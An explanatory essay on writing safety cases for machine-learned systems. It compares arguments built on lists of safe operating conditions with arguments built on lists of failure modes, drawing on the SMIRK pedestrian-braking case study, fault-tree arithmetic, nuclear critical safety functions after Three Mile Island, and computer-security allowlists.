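# Safety Cases for Learned Systems: Listing Safe Operating Conditions or Listing Failure Modes

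## What a safety case claims and the two lists it can rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Before a major decision, usually whether to put a system into service, developers in nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence write a safety case, and a regulator or another reviewer examines it. The practice grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following fixed design rules. Critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively (Buhl, Sett et al., *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

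Such an argument has to cover more situations than anyone can examine one by one, so it relies on a list. A condition-based argument lists the conditions under which the system works safely and adds measures to keep the system within them. A failure-based argument lists the ways the system could fail and shows that the design prevents each one or that its result is tolerable. Engineers have long experience with both, but both are harder to write for a learned system, whose behaviour comes partly from a model fitted to data rather than from a written specification.

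### Claims, evidence and scope

The standard definition of a safety case comes from Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard. As the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry words it, the argument must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, takes its definition from Def Stan 00-56.

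Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a maximum yearly probability of a fatal accident. The argument is a set of claims that together imply the objective. Evidence, such as test results, supports the claims, and the scope defines where the safety case applies. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not enough, because the top claim is about the outcome.

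Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The top claim sits at the root and branches into progressively narrower subclaims, until a test report or an analysis can support each one directly. Notes at the side record the context and the assumptions. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the top claim is that System X is acceptably safe to operate within Operating Concept Y, on the ground that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. The guidance also warns that reviewers find it harder to spot an omission than to check what is on the page, so a tree can look more rigorous than it is. Empirical evidence that safety cases work is thin, according to Buhl and colleagues, although most practitioners consider them effective.

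### A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers insist that nobody should put it in a real car.

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision on the assumption that car and object keep their present motion.
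2. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws boxes around whatever it classifies as a pedestrian.
3. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the image goes to a "safety cage". There a second learned model measures how far the image departs from the training data, and hand-written rules reject absurdities such as flying pedestrians.
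4. If the image passes, the car brakes with full force. If it does not, the car does nothing and the driver stays in control.

The developers listed the conditions they designed SMIRK for, called its operational design domain, and deliberately kept them easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road in open country, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

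### Hazard, fault, failure mode, functional insufficiency

A hazard is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable surroundings, can lead to harm. Thomas (2013) defines it similarly, but specifies the surroundings as a particular set of worst-case conditions. In a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. In the first, a missed pedestrian, the car approaches someone and the system does not brake. In the second, "ghost braking", the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Neither hazard is yet an accident. An attentive driver can still brake for the missed pedestrian, but the team judged that a driver would have no chance to counteract ghost braking.

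A fault is a defect in part of the system, such as a loose camera cable or a programming error in the time-to-collision formula. A failure mode is a particular way a component or system stops doing what it should, such as the camera delivering a frozen image or the brake signal arriving late. A loose cable can freeze the image, which can lead to the hazard of a car that does not brake.

But the car can also fail to brake when every cable is intact and all the code works as intended. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, which means that a hazard arises because the intended function is not good enough for the situation. The automotive standard ISO 21448 distinguishes gaps in the specification from performance limits. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an object detector with too low a detection rate as an example of a performance limit. The limit causes harm only under a triggering condition,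 which for a missed object includes the object itself and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an odd appearance.

The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so it does not easily cover a detector that works exactly as designed but performs badly. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that the need for a complement to this "failure-oriented approach" emerged during the standard's revision between 2016 and 2018. A working group produced what became ISO 21448. A list of failures for a learned system therefore has to include functional insufficiencies as well as breakdowns, because a list of broken parts would leave out most of what can go wrong with a pedestrian detector.

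### The two arguments, premise by premise

Both forms depend on a completeness claim, the claim that a list leaves out nothing that matters to safety. A condition-based argument runs:

1. In every situation that fits the listed conditions, the system is safe. *(This premise carries the completeness claim.)*
2. Something keeps the system within the listed conditions.
3. If the system leaves them anyway, a monitor detects this and the system responds safely.

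For an emergency brake like SMIRK, that becomes:

1. On a clear rural road in daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian ahead, the system brakes when a collision with that pedestrian is imminent, and only then. *(Completeness claim: nothing missing from this description makes a difference to safety.)*
2. The driver switches the system on only on such roads.
3. A monitor detects dusk, fog or other traffic.
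4. The system then switches itself off and warns the driver, who brakes as in any other car.

A failure-based argument needs only two premises:

1. For every listed failure, the design prevents it or the consequences are tolerable.
2. The list of failures is complete enough. *(This premise is the completeness claim.)*

For the same brake:

1. The detector misses a pedestrian within 50 metres in no more than 7% of images, and the driver can still brake.
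2. The safety cage rejects objects that are not pedestrians, which makes ghost braking rare enough.
3. A broken camera or radar triggers a warning and leaves the ordinary brakes working.
4. No other failure adds more than a tolerable risk. *(Completeness claim.)*

The 7% is the limit that Borg and colleagues set; the other lines are simplified.

In the failure-based version, the completeness claim is on a separate line that a reviewer can challenge, whereas in the condition-based version it is only implied by the word "every". Borg and colleagues' published summary of the domain describes pedestrians by their number, speed and direction, but not their posture. A separate requirement covers only upright pedestrians, and the developers state that SMIRK is not designed for people who sit or lie on the road. Someone lying on a sunny country road fits the published conditions, but the first premise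 has no support for that person. The condition list needed a variable for posture, rather than another type of road or weather.

Failure-based practice also tends to leave out the claim that the list is complete. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers tend to identify hazards, analyse the risk of each and mitigate it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and then deem the vehicle safe. That conclusion follows only if they identified the hazards that matter. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) gives a more detailed argument for the doors of a train. One unwanted event is that the train departs with open doors, which can happen when the optical encoder is broken and the infrared sensors are faulty. Engineers therefore revise the design to use more robust sensors, then implement and verify the revision. The argument repeats this for every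 critical combination of failures. This method works well for doors because an engineer can name the encoder and sensors involved.

### Why a learned system makes both lists hard

A pedestrian detector has no such inventory and no full written specification. Developers use data sets in place of a detailed specification, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the specification is always incomplete, because the data define correct functioning and nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

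SMIRK's written operating conditions include pedestrians that its training data do not. One requirement is that the detector identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the developers' description of the domain explicitly includes male road workers. The training images contain three simulated figures, none of them a road worker. When Borg and colleagues added the learned part of the safety cage, which rejects images unlike the training data, the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2% on the final test set. Most of the added misses were of one figure, a construction worker who is the only adult man in that test set. Across all distances, misses rose from 54 images to 2,600 for men and from 74 to 87 for women.

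The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle. A single high-definition colour frame has over six million values, and Paterson and colleagues consider it impossible to provide a complete set of inputs for a road scene. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios by varying the figure, its speed, its angle or sideways position, and its starting distance. These scenarios cover a small domain systematically but still only sample it. To extend the results to the rest of the domain, a developer has to assume that inputs between the training examples receive outputs between theirs. The National Academies call such interpolation inherently difficult for some learning algorithms. Objects that nobody had seen when the team collected the data also appear on real roads, even when the road and weather match the listed conditions.

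The way a detector goes wrong makes a list of failures harder to write than a list of operating conditions. An engineer analysing a braking circuit can ask how each component might fail. Paterson and colleagues can name the kinds of error a detector makes (it misses a sign, puts it in the wrong place or gives it the wrong label), but these errors depend on features of the scene and do not correspond to any one part of the network. Before the cage, SMIRK's detector found 99.8% of nearby pedestrians in the final test set and only 84% of those partly hidden from view. "Occluded pedestrian" is therefore a sensible entry for a failure list, but it is also a condition, so the failure list for a learned component starts to become a list of bad conditions.

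Retraining then casts doubt on whatever the developers have established. According to the National Academies, when a new kind of vehicle appears on open roads, engineers must collect data on it, retrain the system's perception model and adapt its controller. The retrained model may handle the new vehicle but do worse on something it handled before. Test results for the old model are not evidence about the new one without some further argument.

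### Which list bears the weight

Hardly any real safety case lists only safe operating conditions or only failure modes. The Ministry of Defence example combines an operating concept with a list of hazards. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) defines the safety of an intended function as correct understanding of the situation and safe behaviour, ensured by components that stay within their design boundaries and by countermeasures when they do not. This is close to a condition-based argument, although the field developed around failure analysis.

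SMIRK's case is mixed as well. Its top claim, that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the domain, is condition-based, but the requirements come from the workshop's two hazards, which are that the car fails to brake when it should and that it brakes when it should not. The hazard list is this short because the hazards are so general, yet it is still not quite complete. In one of 25 system tests with pedestrians, a person starts 20 metres ahead and runs towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK detects the person in the first possible frame and brakes at once, but the car still hits the person at 15.99 metres per second. This collision fits neither hazard, because SMIRK was right to brake and met its requirement to commence braking.

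Still, most of SMIRK's evidence consists of tests that step through the listed conditions, so its safety case relies mainly on the condition list. The support for that list's premises is uneven. The safety cage examines an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never start it. In an early version, Borg and colleagues fed the cage the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. That version could not reject simple objects such as cones, so they now feed the cage only the area around the detected object. If dusk makes the detector miss someone, no part of SMIRK detects that the car has left its listed conditions, and the driver has to notice instead. That is defensible for a driver-assistance system, but Koopman and Widen argue that a car without a driver must by default enforce the limits of its domain itself, and that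 a definition of safety has to include that duty.

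## What follows when either list is incomplete

SMIRK's safety case relies mainly on a list of operating conditions, and the published version of that list does not mention a pedestrian's posture. A mistake in either kind of list can make a safety case too confident or merely too cautious, depending on the kind of list and whether an entry is missing or false. Engineers can work out the effect precisely with a fault tree, because they can derive both lists from the same tree and calculate how each mistake changes the result.

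### Fault trees and success trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes. The method originated at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962, according to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024). At each step the analyst identifies only the immediate causes and joins them with a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes can produce the event above it, while an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The branches end in basic events, such as the failure of a single part, which the analyst does not break down further.

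Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use a canal lock in Utrecht as an example. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at the lock, and either the lock operator or members of the public watching online can raise an alert. The top event, the lock failing to open, occurs if either the electricity or the alert fails. The alert fails only if both the public and the operator fail to act.

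A cut set is any set of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would do so. The lock has two minimal cut sets. One is a power failure alone, and the other is the public and the operator both failing to act. A path set is any set of parts that guarantees success if they all work, and it is minimal in the same sense. The lock also has two minimal path sets, electricity with the public and electricity with the operator.

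To get from one list to the other, engineers turn the fault tree into a success tree. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's guide to the method, give the recipe: replace every event with its opposite, and swap the AND gates and OR gates. The swap follows from De Morgan's laws, by which "not both" means "at least one not" and "neither" means "not the one and not the other". Write E, P and O for the failures of the electricity, the public and the operator, a prime for "does not occur", + for "or" and · for "and". Then:

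- Lock fails = E + P·O
- Lock opens = E′·(P′ + O′) = E′·P′ + E′·O′

Each term in the first line is a minimal cut set, and each term at the end of the second line is a minimal path set. Anyone who has one complete list can therefore work out the other by Boolean algebra, as *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) notes. (This is a much simpler operation than negating a whole safety argument, with its evidence and assumptions.)

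Two complete lists contain the same information, but one can be far longer. In an example from *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, two cut sets correspond to four path sets, because success requires one working part from each of two separate pairs. Ten such pairs would give ten cut sets and 1,024 path sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues expect most systems to have fewer ways to fail than to succeed, which is one reason they prefer to analyse failures.

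### Two votes out of three

Suppose a car has three pedestrian detectors, A, B and C, and brakes when at least two of them report a pedestrian. Each detector misses a pedestrian with probability 0.1, independently of the others. (SMIRK has only one detector, and these numbers are invented.)

The top event is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian. It has three minimal cut sets: A and B miss, A and C miss, or B and C miss. It also has three minimal path sets: A and B detect, A and C detect, or B and C detect. Both lists contain the same pairs because any two of the three form a majority, and the majority determines whether the car brakes.

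Out of every 1,000 pedestrians, on average, all three detectors miss one (0.1³) and exactly two miss another 27 (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), so the car fails to brake for 28, a probability of 0.028. Calculating from the path sets gives the same result. All three detectors find 729 pedestrians and exactly two find another 243, so the car brakes for 972 and fails to brake for the other 28.

Fault tree software often adds the probabilities of the cut sets as a shortcut, which here gives 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The sum is slightly too high because it triple-counts any pedestrian whom all three detectors miss. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the shortcut accurate when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

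### Missing entries and false entries

If the engineers forget the cut set in which B and C both miss, they still count every case in which A and at least one other detector miss. Those cases have a total probability of 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.019. The engineers overlook the nine pedestrians in 1,000 whom A detects but B and C miss, so the safety case understates the risk by about a third.

Suppose instead that they work from safe conditions and forget the path set in which B and C both detect. They then count on the brakes only when A and at least one other detector detect the pedestrian, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.891. The calculated probability of failure is 0.109, almost four times the true figure. The difference is the 81 in 1,000 pedestrians whom A misses but B and C both detect, so the car would in fact stop.

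Whatever the numbers, an incomplete list of path sets can only understate success, since each genuine path set describes situations in which the system succeeds, and an incomplete list of cut sets can only understate failure for the same reason. A missing failure mode therefore makes the safety case overconfident, while a missing safe condition only makes the system less useful. In that case, a regulator may reject a system that is safe enough, or the system may switch itself off where it would have worked.

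Leaving a safe condition off the list makes the system less useful but no less safe, provided there is something safe to do outside the listed conditions. If an automatic emergency brake switches itself off, the driver can still drive the car as usual. A driverless car on a motorway has no such easy fallback, since stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous.

False entries have the opposite effect. Suppose the engineers list all three path sets and wrongly add a fourth, that a detection by A alone is enough. The calculated probability of failure falls to 0.019, as it did when they forgot a cut set. The two mistakes are the same. Someone who forgets that the system fails when B and C both fail is assuming that a detection by A alone is enough, and complementing the shortened list of cut sets produces that false path set.

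| Mistake | In a list of failures | In a list of safe conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A true entry is missing | "B and C miss" is missing: 0.019, too optimistic | "B and C detect" is missing: 0.109, too pessimistic |
| A false entry is present | "A misses" is listed as enough for failure: 0.109, too pessimistic | "A detects" is listed as enough for success: 0.019, too optimistic |

So the arithmetic alone does not favour either list. The argument for listing safe conditions has to be that engineers are more likely to leave out a true entry than to add a false one. There is good reason to think they are, because an engineer who has never thought of a failure leaves it out without making any decision, and a reviewer sees nothing to question. An engineer who lists a condition as safe makes a claim, and the reviewer can ask for evidence. This advantage depends on the evidence the reviewer demands,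 and it is lost if developers may list "clear daylight" as safe after a few successful drives.

Fault tree analysts also leave failures out on purpose. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that a tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, so software discards any with a probability below a cutoff such as one in a trillion. This omission is fairly harmless because the software can calculate an upper limit on the total probability of the sets it discarded, but it cannot do this for failures that nobody thought of.

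One of the handbook's ground rules advises analysts not to model conditions outside the design unless they can justify doing so, which is more troubling for a learned system. The rule saves work on unlikely cases when analysts are modeling a valve, but for a pedestrian detector designed for daylight, it would leave dusk and fog off the tree even though the car may well drive in them.

### A blind spot that all three detectors share

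The calculation so far has assumed that the detectors fail independently. Suppose instead that the developers trained all three on the same images, none of which shows a person lying on the road, and that all three detectors therefore miss anyone lying down. Suppose also that 5% of the pedestrians the car meets are lying down. This is far higher than we would expect, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

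Of 10,000 pedestrians, 500 are in the blind spot, and the car fails to brake for any of them. Among the other 9,500 it fails at the old rate of 0.028, which adds 266 failures. The true probability of failure is therefore 0.0766, but the probability calculated from either list is still 0.028, even though each list includes every combination of the three detectors. The safety case understates the risk by almost two thirds, a larger error than the one caused by omitting a cut set.

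Engineers would correct the failure list by adding one cut set, "the pedestrian is in the blind spot". Its omission made the list overconfident, as omissions from a failure list do. To correct the condition list, they would have to add "and the pedestrian is not in the blind spot" to each of its three entries, because all three are false without it.

The entries are true in the sense that two detectors that report a pedestrian still trigger the brakes, and on this reading the only mistake is the assumption of independence. But nobody can establish in advance that a detector will report a given pedestrian. A safety case can establish that the detector is intact and has passed its tests, and two such detectors are not enough to ensure braking for someone lying on the road. Listing safe conditions protects against forgetting a combination of known parts, but not against forgetting a variable,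 because an engineer who does not know that posture matters will list conditions that include people lying down.

Engineers have long dealt with a version of this problem, which they call common cause failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of check valves that technicians installed backwards, an error nobody noticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards. In their numerical example, three redundant parts each fail with probability one in 1,000, so the chance that all three fail independently is one in a billion. If 1% of those failures have a cause that disables all three parts, the chance rises 10,000-fold, to about one in 100,000. They therefore advise analysts to add a common cause event to the fault tree wherever identical active parts back each other up.

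An analyst who followed that advice would add the right kind of event for three detectors with the same training data, but would have difficulty quantifying it. The handbook takes the share of common cause failures from records of past failures. If the developers' test images have the same gap as their training images, the tests will not reveal the blind spot, and each detector will still appear to miss 10% of pedestrians. Even a test set with the right share of people lying down would not be enough unless the analyst also counted how often the detectors miss the same person. The tests would show that each detector misses 14.5%, but treating those misses as independent would give 0.057 instead of 0.0766.

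The handbook calls calculated probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", because they generally show only that the tree omits more likely ways for the event to occur. This warning sign would not help here, because 0.028 looks plausible.

### What the result assumes

The claim that forgetting to list a safe condition only makes a system less useful depends on three assumptions, each of which is somewhat less reliable for a learned system.

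One assumption is that every outcome is either a success or a failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe this as intrinsic to a fault tree and admit that a valve that opens partway is hard to model. Learned components often produce partial failures too. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), which examines an image-captioning system, finds that the quality of the output varies continuously. A pedestrian detector can likewise draw its box a little to one side or find the pedestrian a few frames late. Engineers can set a threshold to separate success from failure, but they have to choose the right one. The SMIRK test in which the car brakes at once but still hits a running pedestrian is a success if the threshold is "starts to brake" and a failure if it is "avoids the collision".

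The assumption that repairing a part never makes the system worse is harder to satisfy. Engineers call a system with this property coherent, which Caltais and colleagues describe as a failed system remaining failed if more failures occur. Any fault tree built only from AND and OR gates has this property, so you can't tell from the diagram when the real system lacks it. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* mentions a failing engine that would explode if it received more fuel. A pump failure cuts off the fuel and prevents the explosion, so repairing the pump would make matters worse.

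SMIRK's safety cage behaves in a similar way. Its learned part rejected many images of the construction worker, and if that part had broken and let every image through, the car would have braked in most of those cases. Detecting the pedestrian is enough for the car to brake when the cage is broken in this way, but not when the cage works. In a system like this, a condition that engineers correctly found to be safe can become unsafe after a repair, so each entry has to state which parts are working and which are not.

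A better model can also make a learned system worse without any such deliberate veto. Wu, Guo and colleagues (*Fixes That Fail*, 2021) studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of camera images and passes them to car and pedestrian detectors. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors on its output. One pedestrian detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from 34.4 to 27.6. A second detector's average precision hardly changed, but its score for positions as seen from above fell from 50.5 to 48.3.

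The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate further away. Wu and colleagues think that noisy data on distant pedestrians made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like, even close up. When they trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new distance model improved the scores. These results do not strictly refute the assumption of coherence, because the new model was worse at long range and the retraining also changed the detectors. Perfect distance data also raised every score, so a complete repair did help. But developers can rarely make a complete repair, and they cannot conclude from a better score on one model that the whole system is safer.

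The remaining assumption, that the engineers have a correct model of the system's parts, is the hardest to justify for a learned system. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the nuclear industry guide from which NASA's handbook descends, defines a system as an interacting collection of "discrete elements". The analyst chooses how finely to divide it, and the handbook warns that if the model is grossly wrong, the decision will be too. A telephone divides naturally into an earpiece, a cord and a cradle, but a neural network has no such division. If the analyst treats the whole detector as one element, the fault tree leaves out the features of a scene that cause the detector to miss people. If the analyst treats each weight as an element, none of the elements has a failure mode of its own.

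Separate networks do not reliably behave as independent parts either. Wu and colleagues observe that learned models rarely behave like the modules of ordinary software. They construct a case in which the errors of two models cancel out, so a third model that uses both outputs makes perfect predictions. When they replace one of the two with a model that makes no errors, the third model does worse, even after retraining.

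## Success paths, operating limits and allowlists

Since the early 1980s, nuclear engineers have worked from a list of functions that must keep going in any emergency. They adopted it after an accident in which the operators could not tell what had gone wrong.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 much of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after the reactor lost the feedwater that carries its heat away. Closed valves blocked the auxiliary supply that should have taken over, and the operators took eight minutes to find out. A relief valve had also stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hanauer, 1982) lists the errors that made the accident worse. The operators did not recognise that the reactor was losing coolant, so they throttled back the emergency pumps that were replacing it.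 They also believed that the reactor was full because the pressurizer, a tank connected to it, was full.

Emergency procedures at the time typically dealt with one event each, such as a broken steam pipe or a loss of coolant, so operators had to identify the event before they could choose a procedure. At Three Mile Island, several things had gone wrong together. The relief valve had been leaking before the accident, which made it harder for operators to tell that it was stuck open.

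Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation*, thought it unwise to concentrate on the one sequence involving stuck relief valves, because the next serious threat would be different. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also went beyond a better procedure for stuck valves and issued new requirements, which are recorded in its *Task I.C Operating Procedures*. According to the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering, emergency guidelines now had to cover several failures at once, including operators' own mistakes, and give alternate success paths. A success path is a set of equipment and actions sufficient to carry out a safety function.

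The NRC later inspected the new procedures at 28 plants and closed the issue without adding requirements, according to its *Task HF4*. This is modest evidence, since an inspection cannot show how a procedure would perform in a real accident.

### Ten functions and the paths that serve them

Corcoran and colleagues define a safety function as a group of actions that prevents the core from melting or minimises the release of radiation. They identify ten, which Hanauer lists with their purposes:

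| Safety function | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Shut the reactor down so that it produces less heat |
| Coolant inventory control | Keep coolant around the core |
| Coolant pressure control | Keep the coolant in the proper state |
| Core heat removal | Move heat from the core to the coolant |
| Coolant system heat removal | Move heat out of the coolant |
| Containment isolation | Close openings in the containment building |
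| Containment temperature and pressure control | Avoid damage to the containment and equipment |
| Combustible gas control | Remove or disperse hydrogen so that it does not explode |
| Maintenance of vital auxiliaries | Keep the systems that support the safety systems working |
| Indirect release control | Contain radioactive material stored elsewhere in the plant |

The number ten has no special significance. Hanauer gives shorter lists, with five functions for one type of reactor and three for another, and considers them equally correct because they group the same functions differently.

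Designers provide two or more potential success paths for each function. For example, main feedwater and auxiliary feedwater can each carry heat out of the coolant. Corcoran and colleagues add that a path's effectiveness depends on which systems are operable and whether process variables, such as pressure and temperature, are within the equipment's design range. At Three Mile Island, closed valves made the auxiliary feedwater path inoperable. High pressure can make a path ineffective even when its equipment works, since a low-pressure injection pump cannot force water into a reactor that is still at full pressure.

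Corcoran and colleagues give the operator three roles, and the crew at Three Mile Island had trouble with all of them:

1. *Keep the plant ready to respond.* The valves on the auxiliary feedwater line were closed before the accident began.
2. *Run the plant so that disturbances are few and mild.* The plant was operating at power with a leaking relief valve.
3. *Check that the safety functions are being carried out.* The operators misjudged how much coolant was in the reactor.

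The first two roles are about preserving success paths before anyone needs them. Only the last begins with the emergency.

### Acting before the cause is known

Many different events can melt a reactor core, but only by stopping one of a few safety functions, so operators who keep all of those functions going do not need to know which event they face. If coolant is running low, for example, they need to add water whether the coolant is escaping through a stuck valve or a cracked pipe. Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, compare this approach to a doctor stabilising an emergency patient's vital signs before diagnosing the problem.

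It also allows people to use paths that no designer listed. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, an operator rewired an electrical panel to bypass dead circuit breakers and start a set of pumps. Kisner and colleagues describe this as a novel and unanticipated way to remove heat from the core. The operator had to know that the core needed cooling, but did not need a procedure for that fire.

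Diagnosis still matters, because the cause can affect which path is safe to use. If a tube has burst in one steam generator, operators should isolate it and cool the reactor through another, since the damaged one can leak radioactive water. Combustion Engineering therefore kept procedures for recognised events and added a route based on functions:

1. The operators compare the symptoms in the control room with those in the event guidelines.
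2. If they think they recognise the event, they carry out its immediate actions, which take up to three minutes. The authors chose these actions so that they also suit other events with similar symptoms.
3. The operators then check the diagnosis again before they go on to longer-term actions.
4. If they cannot confirm it, or never recognised the event, they check three groups of functions: reactivity, heat removal, and pressure and inventory. A table gives corrective actions for each function that they have lost.

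An operator who confuses two similar events should therefore do no harm in the first few minutes, but it is less clear whether this is enough. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* accepts that function-based procedures can work in theory, but warns that different accidents may produce the same symptoms, and that operators who watch only a few functions may then respond ineffectively. Kisner and colleagues do not claim that such procedures are certain to succeed either. The procedures they studied are meant to give operators time to diagnose the accident, but operators may waste that time on wrong decisions while the accident gets worse.

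### A goal tree for the pedestrian

Mohammad Modarres and colleagues developed a general method for finding success paths, called goal tree–success tree analysis. The goal tree breaks down what the system must achieve, and the success tree shows what equipment and people can achieve it. An analyst can build and use one as follows:

1. State the goal as an outcome, without naming any equipment.
2. Ask how to achieve it, and split it into subgoals that are each necessary and together sufficient. To check a subgoal, ask why it is needed. The answer should be the goal above it.
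3. Continue until the next answer would have to name a piece of equipment or a person. The goal tree ends there.
4. Under each of the lowest subgoals, draw a success tree that joins equipment and human actions with AND and OR gates.
5. Mark each item as available or unavailable and work upwards. A subgoal needs at least one complete path, and the goal needs all its subgoals.

For the function "stop before the pedestrian", a simplified result for a car like SMIRK's would be:

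| Subgoal | Success paths | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the pedestrian | Radar, camera, detector and safety cage together; or the driver | The scene is one the detector can handle; or the driver is watching |
| Command braking in time | Braking software; or the driver's foot | The remaining distance is longer than the stopping distance |
| Bring the car to a halt | Brakes and tyres together | The road has enough grip |

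The radar and camera form a single path for recognising a pedestrian, because the detector receives an image only after the radar has found an object. If either fails, the driver is the only remaining path. The software and the driver also rely on the same tyres, so having a second way to command braking doesn't help on ice.

Grip is the car's equivalent of a reactor's process variables. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 24 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs 47 metres. The brakes work perfectly in both cases, but on the wet road the car would hit a pedestrian 35 metres ahead.

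The tree also accounts for the SMIRK test in which the car braked at once but had too little distance left to avoid hitting someone running towards it. An analyst who starts from "stop before the pedestrian" has to ask how much distance the car needs, which they could overlook if they started from "the system does not brake".

The method helps less with the learned detector. An analyst can split "bring the car to a halt" into grip, braking force and distance because physics relates them. Nobody has a comparable set of necessary and sufficient subgoals for recognising a person in an image. The detector therefore remains a single item in the tree, and most of the difficulty is in the condition "the scene is one the detector can handle".

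### What a reactor licence limits

A success path is useful only if it is available when an emergency begins. Corcoran and colleagues point out that a safety evaluation predicts the result of an event from what started it, the plant's design, the plant's initial condition and what the operators do. If any of these differs from what the evaluation assumed, the prediction becomes less reliable. Operators can control the plant's condition beforehand, though not what will start the next accident.

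In the United States, a reactor's licence does this through technical specifications. Among the tasks of a shift supervisor, Hanauer lists knowing and applying the safety limits, safety system settings and limiting conditions for operation that they contain. Section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations sets out what each one means:

- **A safety limit** is a bound on an important process variable, such as pressure, that protects the barriers around the radioactive material. If the plant exceeds it, the operators must shut the reactor down, and they may not restart it until the NRC agrees.
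- **A safety system setting** is the value at which an automatic device acts. Where the variable has a safety limit, the device must correct the problem before the plant reaches that limit.
- **A limiting condition for operation** is the minimum equipment or performance that safe operation requires. If the plant falls below it, the operators must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow, such as repairing a pump within a fixed time.

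The specifications also require regular tests and inspections, because a backup pump can be broken for months before anyone needs it.

These limits do not require anyone to predict an accident. If one of two emergency pumps fails, the operators have to respond even though the reactor is running normally and the other pump would probably be enough. In the braking example, a similar rule would switch the system off as soon as the camera failed its self-test, even on an empty road. A limit on speed would also apply whether or not a pedestrian was present.

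Operators still need a success path for removing heat after a reactor shuts down, because nuclear fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops. The reactor at Three Mile Island had already shut down when this heat melted its core.

### Default deny

Computer security has a simpler version of the same choice. A blocklist names known harmful programs and lets everything else run. An allowlist names approved programs and blocks everything else, a policy called default deny. Marcus Ranum, who invented the proxy firewall, ridiculed blocklists as "enumerating badness". Tech for Nonprofits' *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) quotes him as saying that a typical antivirus package listed more than 75,000 viruses, while he had installed about 30 legitimate programs on his computer.

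A virus written yesterday can run on a computer that uses a blocklist, because it isn't on the list yet, but an allowlist would stop it for the same reason. A passage of Ranum's essay reposted as *Easy Read* describes the permissive policy, the one that relies on a blocklist, as an arms race in which "what you don't know can hurt you".

An allowlist also blocks harmless programs that nobody has approved. An accountant who needs new tax software has to wait for approval, and an allowlist that identifies programs by their exact contents may block an approved program after an update. Ranum says that few organisations use default deny because it takes dedication, thought and understanding. Someone has to find out what people need for their work. If administrators get tired of complaints and approve whatever people request, the allowlist loses most of its protective value but is still inconvenient.

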